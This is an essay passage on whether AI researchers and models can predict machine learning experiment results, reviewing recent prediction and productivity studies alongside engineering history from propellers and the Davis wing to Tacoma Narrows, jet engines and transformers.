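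A larger sample provides stronger evidence for the AI model. Wen and colleagues started with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was right about 52 percent of the time, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 earlier pairs with the answers. Its accuracy rose to 77 percent on 1,585 test pairs, with a standard error of about one point. Each of these test pairs included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, although Wen and colleagues accept that it may have relied on other superficial clues. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

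The model that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned had never run an experiment. It learned to predict from other people's results, and an engineer who checked 200 guesses a year would need 30 years to get as much feedback. Elite basketball players predicted free throws better than people who had only watched the game, but this model predicted research results well after only reading about research. Wen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning also made the model better at doing research.

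The experts may have had skill they could not use in the test. A researcher deciding between two methods can normally read the code or try both on a small model, and would rarely have to choose after reading two summaries for nine minutes.

### Knowing which results are predictable

Experts who can predict only a few results are still useful if they know which ones. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions about experiments in the natural sciences, experts answered about 20 percent of the questions correctly, and AI models between 14 and 26 percent. But the experts were right 80 percent of the time on the questions they had rated most predictable, and 5 percent on those they had rated least predictable. The models did not identify which questions they would answer correctly nearly as well.

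Practitioners in another field could not reliably predict results either. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on fifteen people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares how they respond. The fifteen practitioners predicted the results of 50 real tests and were right 48.5 percent of the time, or 49.3 percent when they were highly confident. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

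One possible explanation is that some results in chemistry or physics follow from established theory, and a scientist can tell when the theory applies. There is much less theory about which button people will click. Machine learning has some quantitative laws and many results that nobody can derive, so a builder's confidence might be informative on only some kinds of questions. We would have to test how informative it is for each kind separately.

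### Predicting the size of an improvement

AI models can predict the results of some experiments without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) had two models choose the better of two machine learning solutions in 18,438 comparisons. They were right 58.8 and 61.5 percent of the time, while always choosing the more complex solution was right 50.8 percent of the time.

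Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked AI models to predict numerical scores, because a choice between two options doesn't reveal how large a difference the predictor expects. They took a middling solution to each of eight past contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. AI models proposed changes to these solutions and carried them out. In one case, a model added a second classifier to a program that identifies who wrote a spooky story, and the program's error fell from 0.432 to 0.361. Five models then read the code and each proposed change, and predicted the new score.

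Bansal and colleagues analyzed 269 ideas. The best predictor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 percent of the time about whether an idea would raise or lower the score. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, so they shared about half their variance with the real results. Accuracy differed greatly between contests. The model's $R^2$ was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. It predicted that a stronger penalty on large parameters would lower the dog-breed program's score by 1.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of results in that contest), but the change raised the score by one standard deviation.

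An $R^2$ of 0.49 sounds poor, but Bansal and colleagues calculate that someone who always picked the idea Opus 5.5 ranked highest would get about 70 percent of the best idea's gain. Let $x$ be the predicted change and $y$ the real one, each measured from its average in units of its own standard deviation. Their correlation is $\rho = \sqrt{R^2} = 0.7$. If both follow a normal distribution, the average real change for a given prediction is

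$$E[y \mid x] = \rho x$$

The best of ten ideas is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical idea. The highest of ten predictions is likewise 1.54 standard deviations above the average prediction, so the idea with that prediction will be about $0.7 \times 1.54 \approx 1.08$ standard deviations better than a typical idea.

This gain is an improvement over the average idea, not over the current solution, so if most of the ideas are harmful, the one the model picks could be harmful too. Real results also don't follow a normal distribution closely, since most of the ideas had little effect. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be plausible changes that would make the score worse, which increased the differences between ideas. A researcher who has already discarded the bad ideas would probably find the rest harder to rank.

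All five models underestimated the largest effects. When a change really improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. It may seem that we should scale its predictions up, but that would make them worse. A forecaster who can't tell which of several promising ideas will do extremely well should predict a moderate gain for each, and will then underestimate the one that does. To find out whether the predictions are too cautious, we need to know the average result for a given prediction. We can get this by dividing $R^2$ by 0.61, the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted to the predictions:

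$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. Its predictions were slightly too bold overall, even though it underestimated the biggest successes. Similarly, failing to foresee the largest breakthroughs doesn't by itself show that a builder's forecasts were too conservative overall.

Some predictions may succeed without much understanding of the experiment. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model on records of past programs and their results, finds that statistics about the task alone predict many scores. Someone who knows that most programs for a task score around 0.9 can predict 0.9 for the next one without reading it. Predicting why a program will crash was harder, because changing one line can cause a different error.

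### Choosing experiments and predicting them

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and judging what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill in people and AI models. The test separates choosing an experiment from programming it. A person or model acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments and reads reports of the results but never writes the code. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which carries out the experiments and isn't told whether the Researcher is human. Another model rejects descriptions that dictate details of the code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

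The eight tasks covered work such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. In each attempt, the Researcher could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its standard.

The compute multiplier measures how efficiently a model gets results compared with the best expert. Let $C(s)$ be the computing time someone needs to reach a score $s$:

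$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, which both reached. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared older and newer models through intermediate reference models, because a direct comparison with people is uninformative when a model is far better or worse than they are.

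Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its final scores exceeded the expert standard by much less, about 14 percent when measured from a simple starting solution. The experts who made the strongest human attempts showed better judgment about random variation. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance.

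Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in these attempts. Each model read the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments with their scores. They measured error as the absolute difference between the predicted and real scores, divided by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in the attempt.

Suppose the earlier scores were 3.60, 3.46 and 3.52, where lower is better. The changes were 0.14 and 0.06, an average of 0.10. If the next score is 3.40 and the model predicted 3.43, its error is $0.03/0.10 = 0.3$. Predicting the last score again would give an error of 1.2, and predicting the best score so far would give 0.6.

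Across all the experiments, using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score gave 0.561. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because the same experiment can give different results. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this noise alone causes an error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error near 0.41, about halfway between 0.608 and 0.211.

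Jaffe and Sherburn gave this prediction test only to models. The 24 experts proposed some of the experiments in it but did not predict the scores, so the test does not show whether the experts who were best at choosing experiments were also best at predicting their results.

### Two abilities that improve together

Newer models are better both at choosing experiments and at predicting scores. This might be because predicting well is part of choosing well, since a researcher who can foresee a result doesn't need to use computing time to get it. But newer models are better at almost everything, including many tasks unrelated to research, so both abilities could depend on general ability even if predicting is not part of choosing.

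To separate these explanations, we could compare models of equal general ability and ask whether the better predictors among them also choose better experiments. Let $r_{SP}$ be the correlation between skill and prediction, and let $r_{SG}$ and $r_{PG}$ be their correlations with general ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

$$\frac{r_{SP} - r_{SG}\,r_{PG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SG}^2)(1-r_{PG}^2)}}$$

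If skill and prediction each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and 0.81 with each other, the numerator would be $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$, and the correlation of 0.81 would be no evidence of a direct link between them.

Jaffe and Sherburn do not report this calculation, but they find that a model's compute multiplier closely follows its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. General ability is therefore a serious rival explanation. The compute multiplier also doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, while a single smooth curve fits the prediction errors reasonably well. If choosing experiments mostly meant predicting scores, we might expect both trends to speed up together. But the two scales are so different that this comparison is only suggestive.

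Changing one ability and watching the other would be a better test. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to this when they made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its computing efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real improvement. The model also read more widely, which could explain any improvement.

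*rTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that designing an experiment does not help a researcher to predict its result. Six AI models read a recent paper, searched for related work, proposed small experiments, and predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Their predictions were not measurably better than those of a model that had read only the paper and the written proposals. The proposals had to be complete enough for someone else to carry out, so the designers may have known little that the other model did not. A reader may be able to predict an experiment's result as well as its designer can if the designer can write down everything relevant about it.

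### Predicting one's own work with new tools

People can fail to foresee how a new tool will change their work, even though they know that work better than anyone else does. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

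They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent, but it increased the time by 19 percent, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Even after the trial, they believed that AI had reduced their time by 20 percent.

Yet the programmers could predict which tasks would take longest. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual times for tasks with AI, and 0.59 for tasks without it. Years of feedback on how long their tasks took had taught the programmers to estimate the length of a task. But they never did the same task both with and without AI, so practice had taught them little about how the tool affected that length.

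Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the result, and offered to pay them more for accurate predictions. The 54 machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, expected AI to save 38 percent of the time, and the 34 economics experts expected 39 percent. Both groups' predictions were less accurate than the programmers' own. Knowing how to build AI systems seems to have given people almost no advantage over economists in predicting this result.

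The trial does not show that AI tools generally slow programmers down. The participants knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were large and had strict standards. Only 44 percent of the participants had previously used Cursor, the main tool in the trial.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, on ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now appeared to save the returning programmers 18 percent of their time, although the interval ran from a saving of 38 percent to a loss of 9 percent. For the new programmers the saving was 4 percent, and the interval ran from a saving of 15 percent to a loss of 9 percent.

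These figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI programs at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably helped more than it had in early 2025, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much more.

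If the second trial is even roughly right, the returning programmers' original forecast of a 24 percent saving was badly wrong when they made it but close to the truth within about a year. Someone who had learned from the first trial that AI slowed them down would have learned something that soon stopped being true. The tools have kept changing. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight.

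General feedback about past errors may make people more cautious. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI's effect on their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been. Lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, and the survey could not measure their accuracy.

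### Short and familiar experiments

All of these machine learning tests cover work that is small compared with a large training run. Each program in Bansal and colleagues' study had to finish within 15 minutes. The tasks in METR's first trial took about two hours on average. TasteVal allows 40 hours on one processor. Jaffe and Sherburn's published example task uses a model with 33.5 million parameters, and K2-Horizon's largest model has about 11,000 times as many parameters. Someone who can predict small experiments may still be unable to predict an instability that appears only in large ones.

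The methods were familiar too. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted and found no important component that was missing from the published literature. Of the human solutions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published components, and 8 percent modified a component. Predictions about such experiments are in-regime, and success at them is weak evidence that someone can predict what will happen when researchers adopt an entirely new method.

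Clear scoring probably also made the tasks easier. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Developers of a new kind of system often have to decide what counts as progress, and a forecaster has to guess what they will decide.

None of these studies compared each person's skill at running experiments with their accuracy at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn could do so by asking their 24 experts to predict experiments that other people had run. With only 24 people, however, the correlation between skill and accuracy would have to be about 0.4 or higher to be distinguishable from chance. A convincing test would need many more experts and some experiments much larger than any they had run.

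## Normal and radical design in the history of engineering

Most of the experiments in those prediction tests recombined familiar components. Historians of engineering can follow practitioners for decades, including the years when a long-successful method stopped working. Walter Vincenti spent 17 years in aeronautical research for the American government before turning to history. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) gives terms for the difference between improving a familiar device and creating an unfamiliar one.

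### What a designer takes for granted

A device's operational principle is how its parts work together to achieve its purpose. George Cayley set out the operational principle of the airplane in 1809, when he proposed using power to drive a fixed surface through the air so that the air would hold it up. A device's normal configuration is the layout that engineers agree best suits its operational principle, such as an airplane with wings in the middle and a tail behind.

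In normal design, the engineer knows the device's working principle and layout at the outset and has good reason to expect it to work. Vincenti gives the example of aircraft engines before the turbojet. Their designers took for granted that the engine would burn gasoline and drive pistons in a four-stroke cycle, and they knew how to arrange the cylinders. Their problem, often a very hard one, was to get more power from less weight and fuel. In radical design, the layout or even the working principle is largely unknown, and the designer at first hopes only for a device that works well enough to deserve further development.

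Vincenti sorted what engineers know into six categories. The examples from AI in this table are not his.

| Category | Example from aircraft | Example from AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | Wings lift while an engine pushes | A network learns by predicting tokens |
| Criteria and specifications | How hard a pilot should have to pull the stick | A target for the loss |
| Theoretical tools | Equations for airflow | The curvature at which steps overshoot |
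| Quantitative data | Measured propeller efficiencies | Measured best learning rates |
| Practical considerations | What a factory can rivet | How often processors fail |
| Design instrumentalities | Judging a compromise between weight and strength | Judging how far to roll back a run |

Most of these categories consist of truths that an engineer could state, so Vincenti's engineer knows much more than how to do things. But *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) points out that Vincenti's category of theoretical tools includes assumptions that engineers may know to be wrong and use because they are convenient. Such an assumption does no harm while the error stays small, but a forecaster who applies it to a much larger device may not notice when the error starts to matter.

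Stacey and colleagues also object that explicit methods, such as a standard procedure for finding how a product might fail, fit none of the six categories, and they want to add a seventh for them. Their examples show how easily people apply a method outside the conditions in which it was shown to work. Six Sigma was first used to reduce variation in manufacturing, but companies later applied it to product development. One of the researchers watched a company measure the distances between desks to estimate who might be talking to whom.

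### Propeller data without a full theory

From 1916 to 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University. Nobody had a theory that designers could rely on to choose a propeller, so Durand and Lesley varied the shape systematically and measured the results. Their first series had $3 \times 2^4 = 48$ models, combining three values of the pitch (how far a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw through wood) with two options for each of four other features. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* extended the tests to 16 further models, one with adjustable pitch, and several other sets.

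To use such results, a designer had to know when a small propeller would behave like a large one. Let $V$ be the speed of flight, $n$ the number of turns per second and $D$ the diameter. The advance ratio is

$$J = \frac{V}{nD}$$

and the efficiency is the useful power, thrust $T$ times speed, divided by the power $P$ that the engine supplies:

$$\eta = \frac{TV}{P}$$

Two propellers of the same shape have the same efficiency at the same advance ratio $J$, provided that the air's viscosity and compressibility make little difference. A 9-foot propeller turning 25 times a second on an airplane flying at 150 feet per second has an advance ratio of $150/(25 \times 9) \approx 0.67$. A 3-foot model turning 30 times a second has the same ratio in a wind of 60 feet per second, so an engineer can measure the large propeller's efficiency without building it.

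Durand and Lesley needed enough theory to work out, by dimensional reasoning, which quantities to hold equal, but they did not need a theory of how air flows around a blade. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, they compared their measurements with calculations that treated each part of the blade as a small wing, and found the necessary corrections "far from satisfactory". *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the data to examine the accepted explanation of how propellers work, so measurements made without a full theory could help other people improve one.

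Durand and Lesley also checked whether results from small models held for full-size propellers. For *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, they tested five full-size propellers on an airplane and models of the same shapes in the wind tunnel. The efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but the thrust and power were 6 to 10 percent higher than they expected from the model tests. They calculated efficiency from thrust and power, so comparing efficiencies alone would not have revealed the errors in both.

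The K2-Horizon engineers used much the same method when they measured the best learning rates on small models and extrapolated. The results of propeller tests are know-that, and a designer who had never carved a propeller could read them off a chart. They support forecasts for shapes and speeds near those tested. But a designer cannot predict from the chart alone how propellers will behave at speeds where the air's compressibility matters.

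### A wing nobody could explain

American designers in the 1930s usually chose a wing's cross-section from a government catalog of shapes with measured properties. In 1937, a lone inventor named David Davis offered the Consolidated Aircraft Corporation his own shape and kept the formula secret. Vincenti's *The Davis Wing and the Problem of Airfoil Design* (1986) describes how Davis found it. He devised equations with no valid basis in the physics of fluids, then tested the resulting shapes on a board on top of a borrowed Packard. After two years, he decided that testing them all would take the rest of his life. He sat in a chair for three days, concluded that the two constants in his equations should be plus one and minus one, and tested that version on the car.

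Consolidated paid for a test at the California Institute of Technology, where Clark Millikan's staff compared a Davis model with one of the company's own. The results were so good that the staff suspected a mistake. They remeasured both models, tested the Davis model twice more, and polished the rival model to the same finish, but the difference remained. The Davis wing had about 10 percent less drag at the lift required for long-range cruising. As the wing's angle increased, its lift also rose 7 to 13 percent faster than that of most wings tested there. Millikan could not explain these results. He also worried that the advantage might come from the models' unusually small size and disappear on a real airplane.

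Consolidated put the wing on a prototype flying boat and then on the B-24 bomber. Benitez (2026) reports in *The Davis Wing, the B-24 Liberator, and the Self-Made Bet* that American factories built 18,482 B-24s, more than any other American military aircraft of the war. Researchers later attributed the wind-tunnel results to laminar flow, in which air moves over the surface in smooth layers and causes little friction. Later tests showed that slight roughness on the wing's front edge greatly increased drag. Wings in wartime service were seldom as smooth as a polished model, so much of the advantage probably disappeared, as Millikan had feared.

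The B-24 had other advantages that ordinary theory could explain. For a given weight, speed and altitude, the part of the drag that comes from producing lift falls with the square of the wingspan $b$:

$$D_{\text{induced}} \propto \frac{1}{b^2}$$

The B-24 had a wingspan of 110 feet, compared with about 104 for its rival, the B-17. Other things being equal, the longer wing would cut the drag due to lift by about 11 percent. The B-24's wing also had about a quarter less area, so less surface was exposed to friction. Consolidated's engineers built a successful airplane, but that was weak evidence that Davis's airfoil shape was the reason. A laboratory that changes its data, optimizer and model size together may likewise produce an excellent model and credit the wrong change.

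Davis's work was normal rather than radical design, even though he used a secret formula. Vincenti describes a design hierarchy that runs from deciding what an airplane is for, through its overall layout, down to the cross-section of the wing. Davis proposed an unfamiliar wing section, which is at the bottom level, and engineers already knew what a wing section was and how to test one.

### When a long success misleads

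The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and twisted apart four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was one of the most respected suspension-bridge engineers in the world. He had helped to develop a theory showing that the weight of a long bridge and its cables resists bending, so the deck needs less stiffening than engineers had thought. Over three decades, designers used this theory to build longer, lighter and more slender bridges, and the bridges stood. But the theory treated the wind as a steady sideways push and left out the possibility that it could set up a growing oscillation.

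One reviewer noticed that the plans went beyond experience. Theodore Condron, a consulting engineer who examined them for a federal lender, compared the length of the main span with the width of the deck:

$$\text{Golden Gate: } \frac{4200}{90} \approx 47 \qquad\qquad \text{Tacoma Narrows: } \frac{2800}{39} \approx 72$$

Condron suggested widening the deck to 52 feet, which would have lowered the ratio of span to width to 54. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian, relates in *Engineers of Dreams* (1995) that Condron finally gave in, citing Moisseiff's reputation and the approval of other leading engineers. Condron saw that no comparable bridge was so narrow for its length, though he did not foresee the twisting. The success of earlier bridges was therefore poor evidence about this one. The experts' reputations rested on those same bridges, so they could not supply the missing evidence.

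Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker had found a pattern in such failures in *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), which examined the collapses of the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In each case, an influence that had mattered little in early bridges of the type came to matter a great deal as designers built larger ones, but by then they had stopped thinking about it. Suppose a neglected force is 5 percent of the main force in a small structure, and this proportion grows in step with the structure's length. The two forces are equal in a structure 20 times as long, but an engineer who had built only smaller ones would have seen nothing wrong.

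The four accidents came about 30 years apart, and the collapse of two bridges with hollow steel girders in 1970 fit the same interval. Petroski suggested that 30 years is roughly the time it takes for a generation that remembers a method's limits to give way to one that knows only its successes. He thought another major failure might come around 2000. London's Millennium footbridge swayed alarmingly under its first crowds that year but didn't fall. The timing is the weakest part of the theory, because anyone who chooses five accidents from a long list can find a regular interval. These five leave out the Ashtabula bridge disaster of 1876 and the Silver Bridge collapse of 1967, for example. These writers also didn't count the types of structure that engineers enlarged for decades without disaster. The account of how a small influence becomes a large one has much better support, since investigators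 established the cause of each collapse separately.

Bridge builders have also produced knowledge that outlasted their designs. In the Invention & Technology interview *What Engineers Know*, Vincenti describes the Britannia Bridge in Wales, for which Robert Stephenson and his colleagues built iron tubes large enough for trains to run through. Tests showed that the thin plates on top tended to buckle, a problem nobody had studied. Engineers built only a few other bridges of this kind, but they used what Stephenson's team had learned about buckling to design cranes, ships and eventually aircraft. Stephenson's team had deliberately found out how their structure failed, whereas Moisseiff and his fellow designers had three decades of bridges that stood, from which they learned little about the wind.

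### A limit that theory predicted

Tacoma Narrows was a normal design extended beyond the limits within which it worked. A different problem arises when an accepted design is still improving but a better one will replace it. In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant used the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where the usual technology has not failed, but scientific reasoning implies either that it will fail under future conditions or that something quite different would do much better.

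His main example was the propeller. A propeller's tip moves forward with the airplane while it also moves in a circle, so its speed through the air is

$$v_{\text{tip}} = \sqrt{V^2 + (\pi n D)^2}$$

When an airplane flies at 540 kilometers per hour, the tip of a propeller 3.05 meters across that makes 1,400 turns a minute moves at about 269 meters per second, or 85 percent of the speed of sound at an altitude of 6,000 meters. At 900 kilometers per hour, the tip of the same propeller, turning at the same rate, moves faster than sound, at about 335 meters per second. Propeller blades lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. Aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined airplane could fly that fast if it had a suitable engine, and that engineers could make gas turbines far more efficient than the existing ones.

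The record of piston engines did not show this limit. Meher-Homji notes in *The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* that their power rose tenfold between 1925 and 1945, from under 350 horsepower to over 3,500. Anyone who extended the trend would have been right about power for 20 years. But the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so ten times the power makes a given airplane only about 2.15 times as fast, even if the propeller keeps its efficiency.

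Constant identified four people who acted on the theory. Frank Whittle was a young officer in the Royal Air Force, Hans von Ohain a physics student, Herbert Wagner a designer of airframes, and Helmut Schelp an engineer who joined the German Air Ministry. None came from a leading maker of piston engines. The experts had reasons for their doubts. According to the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002), Britain's Air Ministry told Whittle that no existing material could withstand the heat and stress. Meher-Homji writes that Whittle also needed a compressor that would multiply the air's pressure by four, when existing ones managed two and a half, and a chamber with combustion ten times as intense as in the best boilers. NASA acknowledges in a history of its predecessor that the American aeronautical establishment also thought jets infeasible in the 1930s.

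### How much of Constant's account survives

Later writers mostly accept the physics but dispute the emphasis on outsiders. Hermione Giffard, in *Making Jet Engines in World War II* (2016), argues that historians have paid too much attention to the moment of invention. Neither Whittle nor von Ohain got an engine of his own design into production. The established aircraft-engine firms did most of the work of turning designs into usable engines, and they relied on their existing machines, methods and engineering habits. Cattani, Mastrogiorgio and Carignani, in *Resource reallocation across successive systemic innovations* (2024), also treat Rolls-Royce, a major maker of piston engines, as having shaped the development of jets.

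Skill with piston engines therefore proved valuable after the radical change, even though few of the people with that skill had foreseen it. But experience did not always help. Giffard finds that some firms persisted with awkward designs because they had experience with certain parts. Makers of steam turbines, whose product most resembled a jet engine, nearly all failed because they were used to building heavy machinery that did not have to fly.

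Historians and engineers also disagree about where the story begins. In a review for IMechE, Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, John Mortimer objected that Giffard's thesis started in 1936, although Whittle had begun looking for an alternative to the propeller in 1928. Whittle's patent became public in 1931, and details circulated among German companies and research establishments that year. If the German inventors had read the patent, their success would not be independent confirmation that outsiders see further. A correspondent in IMechE's *Readers letters* replied that the government's Royal Aircraft Establishment had started research on gas turbines for aircraft in 1926, after a paper by one of its scientists, Alan Griffith. Griffith was an insider, though not at an engine company, and he at first wanted his turbine to drive a propeller.

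The anomaly may also have been less presumptive than Constant thought. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982) describes dissatisfaction with piston engines as widespread by 1935, so some people were probably responding to limits they had met in practice. Whittle's first proposal came several years earlier and fits Constant's account better.

Even if outsiders started the turbojet revolution, that doesn't show that outsiders forecast better than builders. We remember Whittle because he was right, and nobody has listed the outsiders who predicted the end of the piston engine for bad reasons. A builder's long record with one kind of device is little evidence that no other kind will replace it, but an outsider needs an argument like the one about propeller tips to forecast better.

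### Transformers, scale and reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a classification of the main developments in language models in Vincenti's terms. His definitions suggest that a development is normal if its designers kept the known working principle, kept the usual layout, and had good reason to expect success. The economist Brian Arthur uses a stricter test for radical novelty. In *The structure of invention* (2007), he counts a technology as radically new only if it achieves its purpose by a principle new to that purpose. Watt's steam engine therefore counts as an improvement of Newcomen's, despite its enormous importance.

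| Development | Working principle | Layout | Reason to expect success | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Same for the whole model, new for a major part | New | Limited | Radical for the network, normal for the whole method |
| Enlarging transformers | Same | Nearly the same | Good for loss, poor for particular abilities | Normal |
| Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | Disputed | Same network, new kind of training | Mixed | In between |

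A recurrent network reads one token $x_t$ at a time and updates a running summary, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. It cannot process the thousandth token until it has processed the 999 before it. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed this recurrence and let each token draw directly on the others through a mechanism called attention. The resulting network, the transformer, can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Other researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the model still learned by gradient descent to predict tokens. The transformer can therefore be seen as a new component in a familiar device, a neural network that predicts text, but for people designing the network itself, it replaced the usual layout.

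The replacement of recurrent networks partly resembles Constant's case. Recurrent networks were still improving in 2017, but anyone could work out that their step-by-step calculation would make poor use of processors that do thousands of things at once. But the people who acted on this were experienced builders at a leading laboratory, and their expertise in the old design did not stop them from replacing it.

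Enlarging transformers is the clearest case of normal design. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2, and almost the same layout. The dispute here is over what counts as success. OpenAI had good reason to expect a lower loss, but much less reason to expect a model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. On Arthur's criterion, new uses do not make a technology radically new, since personal computers acquire them all the time. But the label "normal" gives a forecaster little assurance about what the next model will do, because a forecast can be out-of-regime even when the design is normal. Tacoma Narrows was a normal design, and so was Meta's largest model, whose loss spiked when the smaller models' had not.

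Reasoning models are the hardest to classify as normal or radical design. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported training an existing language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model learned to write out long chains of reasoning, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The network was an ordinary transformer, and both reinforcement learning and written reasoning were already in use, which supports calling this normal design. But earlier models had mostly learned by imitating text, while this one learned from whether its own attempts succeeded, and it got better answers by using more computation on each question. If that is a new principle for the purpose of answering questions, it is radical by Arthur's criterion. Arthur accepts that such cases are often debatable, and Vincenti allows for "middle levels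 of novelty".

### What a forecaster could check beforehand

These labels are of limited use for forecasting because nobody can tell from a design how far it will spread. In 2017 the transformer was a promising way to translate between English and German. If it had gone no further, we might now think of it as we do of the Davis wing, an odd component with a brief success. But people can often recognize a design's novelty from the start. Vaswani and colleagues knew that they had removed the recurrence, and Condron could calculate his ratio from the plans.

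Before trusting a builder's forecast, someone could therefore check which principle and layout it assumes and whether it would still hold if either changed. A forecast that loss will keep falling as transformers grow depends on the design staying much the same. A forecast of what AI will do in ten years usually has to cover designs that do not yet exist, so the builder's record with transformers supports it less.

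The forecaster could next compare the planned system with the largest and most varied ones that engineers have already built, as Condron did. A run with ten times the computing power of any before it is outside that range, whatever its designers' reputation. The forecaster could also ask which effects the designers have neglected because they were small, and whether any of these grows faster than the rest of the system. Small tests can sometimes reveal such an effect early. For example, researchers reproduced the instabilities of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate.

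Finally, the forecaster could look for an argument that the present design must meet a limit, or that another would do much better. The transformer, for instance, compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. This doesn't prove that something will replace the transformer, because engineers may find a way to reduce the computation while keeping the same basic layout. The argument about propellers had the same weakness. It showed that they would lose efficiency near the speed of sound, but they are still the better choice for many slower aircraft.

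None of these checks requires the ability to complete a training run, but some require knowledge that builders are likely to have. Condron's calculation was a simple division, but he thought to divide the span by the width because he was a bridge engineer.

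## Three kinds of tacit knowledge in AI laboratories

Condron could state his objection to the Tacoma Narrows plans in one line of arithmetic, but engineers cannot always put what they know into words. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. A builder who defends a forecast by citing a feel for how models behave appeals to tacit knowledge. How well that knowledge supports the forecast depends partly on why the builder can't put it into words.

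Polanyi's best-known example is a cyclist, who obeys a rule of physics without knowing it. To stay upright while leaning at an angle $\theta$ and moving at speed $v$, a cyclist must steer along a curve of radius

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 meters per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 meters, and at twice the speed it is about 117. Someone who learned the formula would still fall off before finishing the calculation.

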